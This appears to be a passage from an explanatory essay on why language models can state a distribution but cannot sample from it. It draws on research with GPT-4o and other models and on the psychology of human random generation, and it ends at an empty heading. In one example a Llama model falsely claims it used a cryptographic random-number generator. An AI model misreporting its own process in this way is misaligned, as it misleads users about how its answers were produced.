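# When a language model can describe a behaviour but cannot perform it

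## What it means to describe a norm without performing it

A language model can correctly describe how something should be done and still not do it that way. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o can explain that a fair pick from 1 to 100 gives each number a one in a hundred chance. But when Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly asked it for a random number in that range, 78% of its answers were 42.

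"Choose each option equally often" and "do not give in to pressure" are norms, meaning standards that behaviour can meet or miss. Researchers have several names for the gap between stating a norm and meeting it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto call it a "knowledge-to-simulation gap" in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), after finding, first with biased coins and then with survey answers, that models struggle to sample from distributions they seem to know. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, use "knowing-doing gap", a term from earlier work on agents that work out the right action and then take another. "Knowing" is a generous word here, because researchers observe only a correct statement and behaviour that does not match it.

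### Four kinds of statement

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish four kinds of statement a model can make. It can state a norm, such as that a uniform choice gives every number the same probability. A reader can check this claim about uniformity in a textbook, and it implies nothing about the model. The model can also endorse the norm as its own value ("I try to be impartial when I pick"). It can predict its behaviour, for instance that it would answer 42 about once in a hundred requests. And it can explain how it reached an answer it has already given. The last three are self-reports because they are about the model.

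A correct statement of one kind is weak evidence for the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives an example. When asked for a random number, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, picked 53 in all four replies. After extra training to make its output more varied, three of four replies attributed the number to a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator", and two of those three numbers were again 53. The request gave the model no generator to call, so this account of where the number came from was false, even though it reflected a sound idea of what randomness requires.

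Endorsement has a longer history in philosophy, because people also act against what they sincerely profess. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet an insightful comment from a black student surprises her more than the same comment from a white one, and this bias affects her grading. Juliet is sincere, but philosophers disagree about whether she believes what she says. Zimmerman and Gendler think she does, because they take belief to be whatever governs our thoughtful, evidence-sensitive responses, and see her reactions as mere habit. Hunter's view ties belief to action, which implies that she does not.

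Schwitzgebel rejects the choice between yes and no. On his account, to believe something is to have a cluster of tendencies, and Juliet has only some of them. "Yes" is good enough for someone who wants to know which side she would take in a debate, and "no" is good enough for a black student wondering whether to take her class. An accurate answer lists which tendencies she has. This approach is also useful for language models, because it leaves open whether they believe anything at all.

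### Dispositions

A disposition pairs a condition with a result. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses, a fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. A model's answers vary from one request to the next, so its dispositions have to be rates of behaviour over many occasions of the same kind. Personality psychology reached a similar position after a long debate over whether stable traits exist. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* recounts that Epstein proposed inferring traits by aggregating over many occasions, and that Fleeson and Jayawickreme treat a trait as a distribution of momentary states.

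A single reply doesn't show how often a model gives that answer. If a model replies "42" once, it may be choosing uniformly at random, or it may always reply "42". Ten identical replies are strong evidence against uniform choice, because a model choosing uniformly among 100 numbers would produce such a run about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, base a testing method on this point. They run the same request many times with the prompt and settings fixed, and count the outcomes. Each run is an independent call, which means it uses a new connection with no earlier context. However, a finite sample may miss rare outcomes, and the result holds only for that model, prompt and configuration. With a closed commercial service, nobody outside can verify that the calls are independent.

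How a model is configured can matter more than which model it is. *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark of value alignment, tested five models under each of five instructed personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and gave each of the 25 combinations a trust score. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. A claim that a model is disposed to do X is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration.

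Comparisons over many answers can also show that what a model says agrees with what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy reading of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then inferred the hidden number from one type of answer and used it to predict the other. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

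So language models do not always show this gap. But those decisions, unlike a random pick, usually have one best choice given a belief and a payoff, and the strongest models came close to switching between actions at a fixed threshold. A habit of settling on the single best answer would help with such decisions but do harm when the norm calls for varied choices.

### How a model produces an answer

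A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which divides every logit before the conversion. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives the T = 1 column below.

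| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Higher temperatures flatten the distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens. A separate component, the decoder, then either takes the top token every time or samples. To sample, it draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. If the hardware and software conditions stay fixed, the same text produces the same logits every time, and only the draw introduces randomness.

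Describing a norm and performing it require different logits. To write "each number has a probability of one per cent", a model needs a high logit for each of those words in turn. To perform the norm, it needs equal logits for a hundred different numbers (supposing that each number is a single token). Writing the sentence correctly doesn't require the model to have those equal logits. A 70/30 choice at temperature 1 requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between two logits. With a gap of 5, the model picks the favoured option 99.3% of the time. Gu and colleagues add that tokens often don't match actions. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so a model choosing between them has to set the right odds at the word that differs.

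This research often uses two kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so researchers get answers from it by giving it a pattern to continue. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) gave base models three requests for a number, with the first two answered 4 and 9 and the third answer left blank. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products, has had further training to follow requests and give the answers people prefer.

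### Measuring the miss

The usual measure of how far behaviour falls from a target distribution is total variation distance, or TV. For a target P and observed frequencies Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is 0 when two distributions match perfectly and 1 when they share no outcome. If a model is told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 but answers A every time, the differences are |0.7 − 1.0| = 0.3 and |0.3 − 0.0| = 0.3. The distance is half their sum, 0.3, which means 30% of the probability is on the wrong answer. Jang and colleagues got this result from GPT-4o in 200 calls, though the model gave the correct proportions when they asked it to describe the distribution.

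The figure needs some care when there are many options and few calls. A model that chose perfectly uniformly among a hundred numbers would still show a TV of about 0.27 after 200 calls, because some numbers would come up more often by chance. After one call it would score 0.99, the same as a model that can only say 42. For models with public weights, Ansari avoids this problem by not sampling. A fixed prompt with no history defines a single set of probabilities, so one can measure the disposition directly by adding up, for each number, the probabilities of the common ways of writing it and then stopping.

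### Three reasons for a mismatch

When a model states a norm correctly but behaves differently, it may lack the ability the norm requires, or it may have the ability but not use it in that setting. If the statement is a self-report, it may instead misdescribe the model, and there may be nothing wrong with the behaviour.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't using it. They told models to act as a security patrol and pick one of four servers to inspect. They specified in the prompt that each server should have an equal chance, so that an attacker watching the pattern could not exploit it. The attacker targets the least-inspected server and succeeds with probability 1 − min(p), where min(p) is that server's share of inspections. If the model inspects all four equally, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024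 independent calls, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time, so the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time.

The same researchers found, however, that strong models can turn a random seed, a starting number supplied from outside, into a draw from a target distribution, at least when the conversion is simple. The models can even work through the code of a simple random-number generator without running it. They can do the arithmetic, but unaided they lack a fresh random number to start from. Whether that counts as a missing ability or an unused one depends on how one defines the ability, and it seems more useful to ask which changes of setting restore the performance.

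A glass wrapped in packing material is a close parallel from philosophy. Many philosophers would say that the glass is still disposed to break when struck, and that the packing masks this disposition. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. The second kind of description is safer for models because it states the conditions under which the behaviour occurs.

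Misreporting is separate from both, and it need not involve intent to deceive. Llama's imaginary generator is a misreport. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reproduces a more accurate passage of model reasoning. The text goes through song lyrics, the time of day and imaginary coin flips, states that a truly random number is hard to come by "without an actual method or tool", drops 42 as possibly "too cliché" and ends on 43. This account of the difficulty is about right, though it doesn't make the pick any more random.

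### Why randomness is a good test

People ask models to break ties and stand in for coin flips, so random choice has some practical interest. It is useful to research mainly because so little about it is open to dispute. "Equal probability" has one meaning, whereas reasonable people disagree about what honesty requires in a given conversation. Nearly every adult and nearly every chat model can state the norm, and conduct can be measured as a number. Training favours approved answers when a model is asked about its values, but it is hard to see what would reward a false account of how often it picks 42. When a model's statement and conduct differ here, the likely causes are therefore ability and setting.

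Jang and colleagues argue convincingly that the test is fair even though a neural network is a deterministic calculation. The decoder supplies the randomness, so the network only has to give the decoder the right probabilities, which it can write out when asked.

Sampling norms are also unusual in that no single answer can break them, which limits how far the lesson applies. The number 42 is an acceptable random number each time it appears, and the fault shows only in the distribution of many answers, which a model answering independent calls has no access to. A model that gives in to pressure, however, breaks its rule within one conversation, where the rule and the lapse may be only a few lines apart.

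## What people do when asked to behave randomly

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have asked people to produce random sequences and measured how far they depart from chance. Lancaster University's *Random generation performance*, a set of notes on the method, gives a typical instruction, which is to imagine a hat containing the numbers 1 to 10 on pieces of paper, shake it, draw a piece, read out the number, put it back and repeat. Other experimenters ask for imaginary coin tosses, letters or button presses.

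Most people switch between options too often and avoid long runs of the same one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had predicted this for anyone untrained in probability. In *Sequential Response Bias*, Wagenaar (1972) reviewed 15 experiments and found only one whose author thought the participants had chosen randomly. In that experiment, people stamped an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that it was easier to keep using the same stamp than to pick up the other one, which would have offset the usual tendency to switch.

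### Measuring how often people switch

The alternation rate is the share of steps in a sequence at which the symbol changes. A run is an unbroken stretch of one symbol, so a sequence with r runs has r − 1 changes, and n symbols have n − 1 steps between them. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, accordingly define the rate as

P(A) = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

The 11 coin tosses HHTHTTHHHTH form seven runs: HH, T, H, TT, HHH, T and H. The outcome therefore changes at six of the ten steps, a rate of 0.6. The rate is 0 for a sequence that never changes and 1 for one that changes at every step. A fair coin averages 0.5.

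A fair coin gives six or more changes in ten steps about 38% of the time, so a rate of 0.6 in one short sequence could easily be chance. The evidence comes from averages over many sequences, which Falk and Konold gathered from experiments by Bakan, Falk, Wiegersma, Budescu, Kareev and Rapoport. The results for two-symbol sequences are very similar.

| Experiment | Symbols per sequence | Mean alternation rate |
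|---|---|---|
| Bakan (1960) | 300 | 0.59 |
| Falk (1975) | 40 | 0.61 |
| Wiegersma (1986) | 120 | 0.56 |
| Budescu (1987) | 20, 40 or 60 | 0.58 and 0.59 (two estimates) |
| Kareev (1992) | 10 | 0.61 |
| Rapoport and Budescu (1992) | 150 | 0.59 |
| Budescu and Rapoport (1994) | 150 | 0.58 |

Budescu's estimates cover only the participants who switched too often. In most experiments a minority do the opposite and repeat themselves too much.

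A small increase in the chance of switching, from 0.5 to 0.6, makes long runs much less common. With a fair coin, a new run has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching at least five symbols. If the chance of switching is 0.6 at every step, that falls to about 1 in 39.

Other habits appear when there are more than two options. Wagenaar's participants, who chose among two to eight options, tended to use every option once before repeating any. They also used the options roughly equally often within any stretch of about seven responses. People who generate digits often slip into counting.

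### A wrong concept or a weak performance

Perhaps people switch too often because they think that is what randomness looks like. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people judge sequences rather than produce them. Falk and Konold combined three such studies, with 491 participants, and rescaled the average ratings so that 0 meant least random and 1 most random. Sequences that switched 50% of the time, as a fair coin does on average, scored 0.83. Those that switched 60% of the time scored 0.99, and those that switched 70% of the time scored 1. Even sequences that switched 80% of the time scored 0.90, while those that switched 20% of the time, which is equally far from chance, scored 0.27.

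Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991), in *The perception of randomness*, conclude that people see streaks in random series and expect more alternation than such series contain. Lisanby and Lockhead found that judges accepted human-made strings as random more often than strings from a random source.

Other psychologists blame memory, attention and habit. Kareev proposed that people try to keep heads and tails equal but can only keep track of their last few responses. That alone would raise the rate of changes. If someone insists on two heads and two tails in every block of four, the six possible sequences (HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH and TTHH) contain 12 changes in 18 steps, a rate of 0.67. In balanced blocks of six the rate is 0.6, and it approaches 0.5 as the blocks get longer.

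Baddeley took nearly the opposite view of memory, arguing that having any memory causes the bias, because without it one choice could not affect the next. Falk and Konold point out that both views can be right. Someone with unlimited memory could take all their earlier responses into account, and someone with no memory would start afresh each time. People's memory falls between the two, so their earlier choices affect later ones, but they can't take all of them into account.

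Experiments disagree about whether pressure makes people's choices less random. Baddeley found more pattern in sequences when people had less time for each choice. Wagenaar found that speed had no such effect, and when eight participants had to do a sorting task at the same time, their choices became less biased. Wagenaar also tested five explanations for the bias (two about memory, two about attention and one about a limited capacity to generate information), and at least three of each one's predictions were wrong.

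Memory limits also don't easily explain the judgements, since participants often have several whole sequences in front of them. But the judgements don't prove that people produce bad sequences because they have the wrong concept of randomness. Falk and Konold warn that someone may judge randomness accurately and still fail to produce it, just as many people can recognise a scene they have seen before but can't draw it well. Wagenaar makes a similar point about drawing a butterfly, which takes both an idea of what a butterfly looks like and the skill to draw it, so a bad drawing doesn't show which of them is missing.

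### The definition and the tacit concept

A person's "concept" of randomness can mean two things here. Many people can recite a definition, for example that each toss of a fair coin has even odds whatever came before. They also have a tacit concept that guides how they react to a sequence, and it need not match the definition.

Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, compare the sequences HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT. A fair coin produces each with a probability of 1 in 256. People who know this still wonder whether the coin is fair when they see the eight heads. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this suspicion answers a different question, namely how strongly a sequence x suggests a random source over a regular one:

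randomness(x) = log P(x | random) − log P(x | regular)

Suppose the regular alternative to a fair coin is a two-headed coin, which always lands heads. Eight heads in a row are 256 times as likely with the two-headed coin as with the fair one, while HTHTTHTT rules out the two-headed coin. So a person can consistently believe that a fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence and still find only the eight heads suspicious.

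This formula doesn't by itself explain why people prefer an alternation rate of 0.6 or 0.7 to one of 0.5. The explanation also depends on which regularities they notice. Falk and Konold hypothesise that people tacitly try to find a short description of a sequence and call it random if they fail. They had 97 people rate the randomness of 21-symbol sequences and 80 others memorise the same sequences. When they averaged the results at each alternation rate, the ratings correlated at 0.94 with memorising time but only 0.63 with a standard mathematical measure of randomness. Sequences with somewhat too many switches were the hardest to memorise, although in principle their regularity was as useful for memorising as that of sequences with too many repeats.

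A simple score predicts the difficulty well. It gives one point for each run of identical symbols and two for each alternating stretch. XXXXXXOOOXXOOOOOOOXXX, with an alternation rate of 0.2, has five runs and scores 5. XXOXOXOXOXOOOXXOXOXOX, with a rate of 0.8, has three runs and two alternating stretches, so it scores 7.

These correlations are between ten pairs of group averages, which makes them look stronger than they would be for individuals. Falk and Konold also concede that their data fit a rival account by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people expect even a short stretch of tosses to contain about as many heads as tails. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because sequences balanced in this way are also the hardest to encode.

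In judgement studies, most people seem to judge how random a sequence is by how it looks. A few participants apply the textbook definition and give every sequence the same rating, because a random process is equally likely to produce any of them.

### How people might produce a sequence

Guseva, Bogler and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation*, describe two models of what happens between one response and the next. The first, which Baddeley and colleagues published in 1998, works like this for someone generating digits:

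1. The person selects a schema, a ready-made rule for finding a next response, such as "take one away from the last number".
2. The schema proposes a response. After 7, it proposes 6.
3. The person compares the proposal with a running record of recent responses in working memory.
4. If the result fits the person's notion of randomness, the person says it. If not, the person suppresses it and goes back to step 1.

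If the last three responses were 9, 8 and 7, adding 6 would look like counting down, so the person should suppress it and try another schema.

In this model, the wrong-concept theory and the weak-performance theory can both be true. A mistaken notion of randomness would affect step 3, where people would reject repeats that a fair process would allow. Limited memory would shorten the record, and habit would affect which schemas come to mind. Someone who is bad at suppressing responses will count in sequence, and someone who doesn't keep the record up to date will tend to cycle through the options. A language model answering independent calls has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't overcorrect by rejecting repeats.

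The second model, by Jahanshahi and colleagues, uses a network of associations between numbers instead of schemas. Habit makes some links stronger than others, especially those between neighbours such as 3 and 4. If all the links were equally strong, choices would be random. A controller with limited capacity has to suppress the stronger links. It also blocks the numbers the person has just used, so the person avoids repeats.

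In both models, behaving randomly takes effort because people have to override their habits, so someone who perfectly understands what "random" means can still produce a patterned sequence.

### How the request changes the result

If the bias came only from a fixed concept or a fixed memory limit, the wording of the request should matter little. Guseva and colleagues tested this online by giving each of 388 people one of five instructions. Each person then made 1,000 choices between the two sides of a coin, and everything else was almost identical.

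The researchers measured conditional entropy, which here means how uncertain the next choice is to someone who knows the previous three. It ranges from 0 bits for a fully predictable sequence to 1 bit for a completely unpredictable one.

| Instruction (in brief) | People | Median conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose so irregularly that an observer would see no pattern | 80 | 0.94 |
| Toss a coin in your head and report the result | 85 | 0.92 |
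| Choose randomly | 80 | 0.84 |
| Say which of two coins is darker (they were identical) | 70 | 0.83 |
| Choose freely and spontaneously | 73 | 0.75 |

Asking people to be irregular or to toss a coin mentally produced significantly less predictable sequences than the other three instructions. People told to "choose randomly" did not differ significantly from those told to choose freely, even though "choose randomly" is the most direct request for randomness. Guseva and colleagues suggest that imagining an observer or a physical process may help, or that the word "random" may bring misconceptions with it. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also excluded 62 people who realised that the coins were the same, so those who judged the coins were a selected group.

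People told to "choose randomly" switched too seldom on average, the reverse of the classic result. Their average run was 3.04 choices long, compared with 2.00 in computer-generated sequences. People who imagined tossing a coin switched slightly too often, with an average run of 1.88. The standard deviation in the "choose randomly" group was 3.49, larger than the average, so a few people with very long runs may account for much of that group's result. Making 1,000 key presses, one every couple of seconds, is also tedious, and repeating the last key may be the easiest way through it.

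People can also behave more randomly when nobody mentions randomness. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a player who favours one side or follows a pattern, so the best strategy is to choose each side half the time, unpredictably. Rapoport and Budescu found that people playing this game chose more randomly than people asked to produce a random sequence.

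It isn't clear why the game helps. Players have a reason to be unpredictable, but they also have an opponent to think about, and Falk and Konold treat the competition as a way of interfering with players' memory of their own choices. Either way, the rates near 0.6 in the table of experiments come from standard requests and aren't the limit of what people can do.

### Whether the task is fair

Raymond Nickerson concluded in a 2002 review that people are generally poor at producing and recognising random sets, but he objected that experimenters often give them ambiguous or misleading instructions. Ayton, Hunt and Wright had likewise called the tasks logically problematic in *Psychological conceptions of randomness* (1989).

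The instruction to be random is ambiguous because "random" can describe either a process or its product. A fair coin produces every possible sequence of 100 tosses with the same probability, so no single sequence is a wrong answer when someone is asked to imitate a coin. Wagenaar acknowledged this paradox but replied that some sequences are more believable than others as the output of a random source, and that no participant ever had trouble with the instruction. This reply seems adequate for averages over many people, since a group of fair coins would not average 0.6.

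Experiments on random behaviour work less well when the experimenters ask for something that isn't random. Guseva and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants had to make a "completely jumbled" sequence, without consecutive digits such as 1-2-3-4-5. Random digits sometimes come in order, so a participant who avoids this has followed the instructions but will look biased.

*Assessing the "bias" in human randomness perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2014) reports that studies with better-designed tasks still tend to find some bias, though people do considerably better than earlier research implied. It also argues, as Hahn and Warren first did in 2009, that part of this bias is justified, because people only ever see short stretches of chance events, and in short stretches some patterns really are more likely to be missing than others.

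In a short series of coin tosses, two heads in a row (HH) occur as often on average as a head followed by a tail (HT), but more sequences have no HH because streaks bunch together. Across the eight possible outcomes of three tosses, HH and HT each occur four times. But HHH contains HH twice, so only three outcomes contain HH, while four contain HT. In 20 tosses, four heads in a row and three heads followed by a tail each appear 1.0625 times on average. Yet the four heads appear at least once in only about 47% of sequences, compared with about 75% for the other pattern. Someone who remembers whether a pattern appeared, but not how often, would have good reason to think of streaks as rare.

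Warren and colleagues showed 12 students 600 random binary digits and then had them produce 600 of their own in blocks of 20. The usual measure is the average number of times a pattern appears, and by that measure the students produced too few runs of four identical digits. But when the researchers counted the share of blocks in which each pattern appeared at least once, the students' output was much closer to chance. The students mostly left out the occasional blocks with many repeats. The resemblance to chance held for patterns of up to four or five digits and weakened considerably for longer ones.

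With 12 participants, this is only preliminary support, but it shows that the same sequences can look biased or nearly random depending on the statistic. The argument works better as a defence of people's expectations than of the sequences they produce, because a faithful imitation of a coin would include the rare long streaks.

Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, add that judging randomness is mathematically hard. Over 20 tosses, a fair coin's alternation rate can easily fall between 0.3 and 0.7. A sequence of that length therefore gives a person, even one with the right concept of randomness, very little evidence for telling a rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

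### Inferring knowledge from performance, and performance from knowledge

Wagenaar tested whether people who judge randomness badly also generate it badly. In one experiment, 110 candidates for officer posts in the Dutch army each wrote down 100 random binary responses. They then picked the sequence that seemed most random from each set of seven. On average, the two tasks gave similar results. The sequences they preferred repeated a symbol with a probability of about 0.39, and their own sequences did so with a probability of 0.43.

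The individual results, unlike those averages, do not suggest that people simply reproduce their idea of randomness. The correlation between people's bias in judging randomness and their bias in generating it was only 0.27, so one bias accounted for about 7% of the variation in the other. Correcting for imprecise measurement with Wagenaar's reliability figures raises the correlation only to about 0.34. A group can therefore show the same bias in judging and generating, even though one member's judgments are a poor predictor of how that member will perform.

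Wagenaar also tested whether changing people's concept of randomness would change the sequences they produced. Ten people practised picking out the truly random sequence, with the correct answer available after each attempt, and became fairly accurate. Afterwards their own sequences were less biased from one response to the next, but patterns over several responses did not change significantly. The study was small and had no control group, but the result is what one would expect if a mistaken concept caused some of the bias and the difficulty of producing a sequence caused the rest. Griffiths and colleagues cite a more successful attempt by Neuringer, who removed biases by teaching participants the statistical properties of random sequences. They take it as evidence that memory alone can't explain the errors.

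A patterned sequence is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't know what randomness is. The person may have the right idea but lack the skill, or may do much better when the request mentions an observer or when there is a game to win. Knowledge is an equally weak guide to performance. Wagenaar's trainees learned to recognise random sequences but still produced patterned ones. To find out why a particular person fails, a researcher has to test recognition separately from production and try more than one way of asking.

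## How language models fail to sample distributions they can state

Researchers can separate knowing a distribution from sampling from it more cleanly in a language model than Wagenaar could in people. The model keeps no memory between independent calls, so researchers can give it the same request hundreds of times. Jang and colleagues did this in July 2026, mostly with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

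### Two hundred requests for a single outcome

The researchers stated a target distribution in the prompt and asked GPT-4o for one outcome. They tested seven distributions, repeating each request in 200 independent calls at temperature 1.

| Target in the prompt | What GPT-4o answered | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0.00 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time | 0.30 |
| 5 70%, 4 30% | 5 every time | 0.30 |
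| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The likeliest option in 98% of calls | 0.48 |
| 1 50%, 5 50%, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The likeliest option every time | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5, 20% each | One number in 94% of calls | 0.74 |

GPT-4o matched only the target that required no randomness. It behaved in nearly the same way in all the other rows, so their differences in TV mostly reflect differences between the targets. A model that always gives the most likely option has a TV of 1 minus that option's probability, which is 0.3 for a 70/30 target and 0.6 for a target whose top option has a probability of 40%.

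The target with two peaks is the most informative. GPT-4o never gave any of the three forbidden numbers, so it had evidently processed the instruction. But it also never answered 5, which it was supposed to do half the time under the same instruction. Unlike a ban, which each answer can obey on its own, an even split exists only across many answers.

When the researchers swapped the proportions, giving B 70%, GPT-4o answered B in all 200 calls, so it wasn't simply defaulting to a favourite letter. It seems to have used the proportions to work out which answer was best.

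When the researchers asked for a random pick without specifying proportions, GPT-4o overused several answers besides 42. It chose 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, heads in 85% of coin flips and G in 47% of requests for a letter. Its random decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76. When the researchers banned 42 or 7, GPT-4o always complied but favoured another number, picking 37 in 52% of calls without 42 and 3 in 71% without 7.

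### How large the logit gap is

A 70/30 split at temperature 1 requires the logits of the two answers to differ by about 0.85. Jang and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's actual gap from the probabilities that OpenAI's API reports for the most likely tokens. A's logit exceeded B's by 6.5 without any instruction about proportions and by 14.75 with the 70/30 instruction, so asking for a mixture made GPT-4o put even more of its probability on A.

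In principle, a higher temperature can offset any gap. At temperature T, the ratio between the two probabilities is

p<sub>A</sub> / p<sub>B</sub> = exp(gap / T)

To get 70/30, this ratio has to equal 0.7/0.3, which gives

T = gap / ln(0.7 / 0.3)

For a gap of 14, the temperature would have to be 14/0.847, or about 16.5, but the interface allows at most 2. At 2, the ratio is e<sup>7</sup>, so GPT-4o would answer B about once in 1,100 calls. At temperature 1, it would answer B about once in 1.2 million calls.

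Even without the limit, a temperature of 16.5 would be unusable. It would flatten the probabilities across the whole vocabulary, including A and B, so most of the output would be neither letter. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10 with Qwen3 models, whose weights Alibaba publishes. The models still missed their targets, and they increasingly failed to give a number where the prompt asked for one.

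Some gaps were smaller. On the 50/30/20 target, the top two options differed by 3.75, a probability ratio of about 43 to 1, which fits the 98% share in the table. Matching that target would still require a temperature above 7.

### Ten ways of asking

People's random sequences change a lot with the wording of the request, so a single prompt could have made GPT-4o look worse at sampling than it is. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5 and two uneven five-way choices. Eight prompts asked for one outcome per call, and the other two asked for a description of the distribution.

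| Prompt | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Report of how often GPT-4o had given each answer in 200 earlier runs | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Report on "the assistant" in the third person | 0.50 |
| Warning about the habit of repeating one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty shuffled examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
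| A sampling algorithm to work through | 0.48 |
| List of 20 outcomes | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

When GPT-4o supplied probabilities, ordinary software made 200 draws from them. With that many draws, chance alone would give a perfect sampler an average of about 0.04 on these five targets, so the descriptions were as accurate as this test can show.

None of the eight sampling prompts brought GPT-4o close to the five target distributions. Only two of the 40 prompt-target combinations gave a total variation distance (TV) below 0.20. In one of them, the warning about repeated answers cut the TV on the 70/30 target from 0.30 to 0.125. But the same warning increased the TV on both uneven five-way targets, so it may have changed which answers GPT-4o favoured without making it better at mixing them.

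The sampling-algorithm prompt told GPT-4o to draw a number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u was below 0.7 and B otherwise. This is a standard and correct method, and on the 70/30 target GPT-4o applied the rule properly in every call. The failure came from u, which GPT-4o had to make up. Its values ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the rule gave A every time. On one of the five-way targets, GPT-4o also failed to apply the rule consistently, giving the answer that the rule assigned to its u in only 20% of calls.

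GPT-4o seems to have composed its lists of 20 outcomes to fit the target distribution. Ten separate calls produced lists in almost the same order. Across the ten lists for the uniform 1-to-5 target, each number appeared exactly 40 times, which is unlikely by chance. When the researchers shortened the list to one outcome, the failure returned in full. A list is therefore closer to a description of the proportions, written as counts, than to 20 random draws.

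### Whether describing is only copying

One objection to calling these descriptions knowledge is that the prompt had already supplied the proportions, so a model that writes "A: 0.7, B: 0.3" after reading "A 70%, B 30%" has done little more than copy. On this view, the experiment compares an easy task with a hard one and shows nothing about what GPT-4o knows.

Jang and colleagues concede that describing is the easier task. But they also ran a test in which GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. They took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults and compared two ways of predicting how the public had answered.

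In "silicon sampling", which some social scientists use as a cheap substitute for a survey, the model answers as one imaginary respondent at a time. The researchers wrote 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked each persona every question once. The pooled answers had a mean total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the real answers. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once per question, without personas, to estimate how the population's answers were distributed, the mean TV fell to 0.22.

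Copying from the prompt can't explain this, because the prompt didn't contain the survey results. GPT-4o may have read some of them in its training data, but if so, its persona answers failed to reflect that knowledge. The descriptions were much more accurate than the persona answers, but 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the probability was on the wrong answers.

The result held up in two further checks. To test whether the personas did badly because they didn't resemble the people Pew had asked, the researchers replaced them with profiles of actual respondents to each question. The distance was 0.48, if anything slightly worse than before. The second check tested whether describing helps only on subjects that GPT-4o has learned well. On the 25 questions it described worst, describing still gave a distance of 0.34, against 0.49 for the personas. Three smaller models with public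 weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B) also did better when describing.

The personas did badly at least partly because each one tended to repeat the same answer. In 57 of 100 pairings of persona and question, the persona gave the same answer all 50 times the researchers asked. Real people who share all six attributes often disagree, so a model that assigns one opinion to each profile will understate how divided the public is.

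This seems a good reply to the charge of copying, but the survey test doesn't measure quite the same failure as the 70/30 prompt, which states the distribution and tells the model to follow it. Nobody told GPT-4o to vary its answers in the survey test, and an imaginary person could reasonably hold a steady opinion. The survey test also requires knowledge of people's opinions, so some of the error may come from wrong ideas about what a given sort of person thinks.

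### A distribution that the model works out for itself

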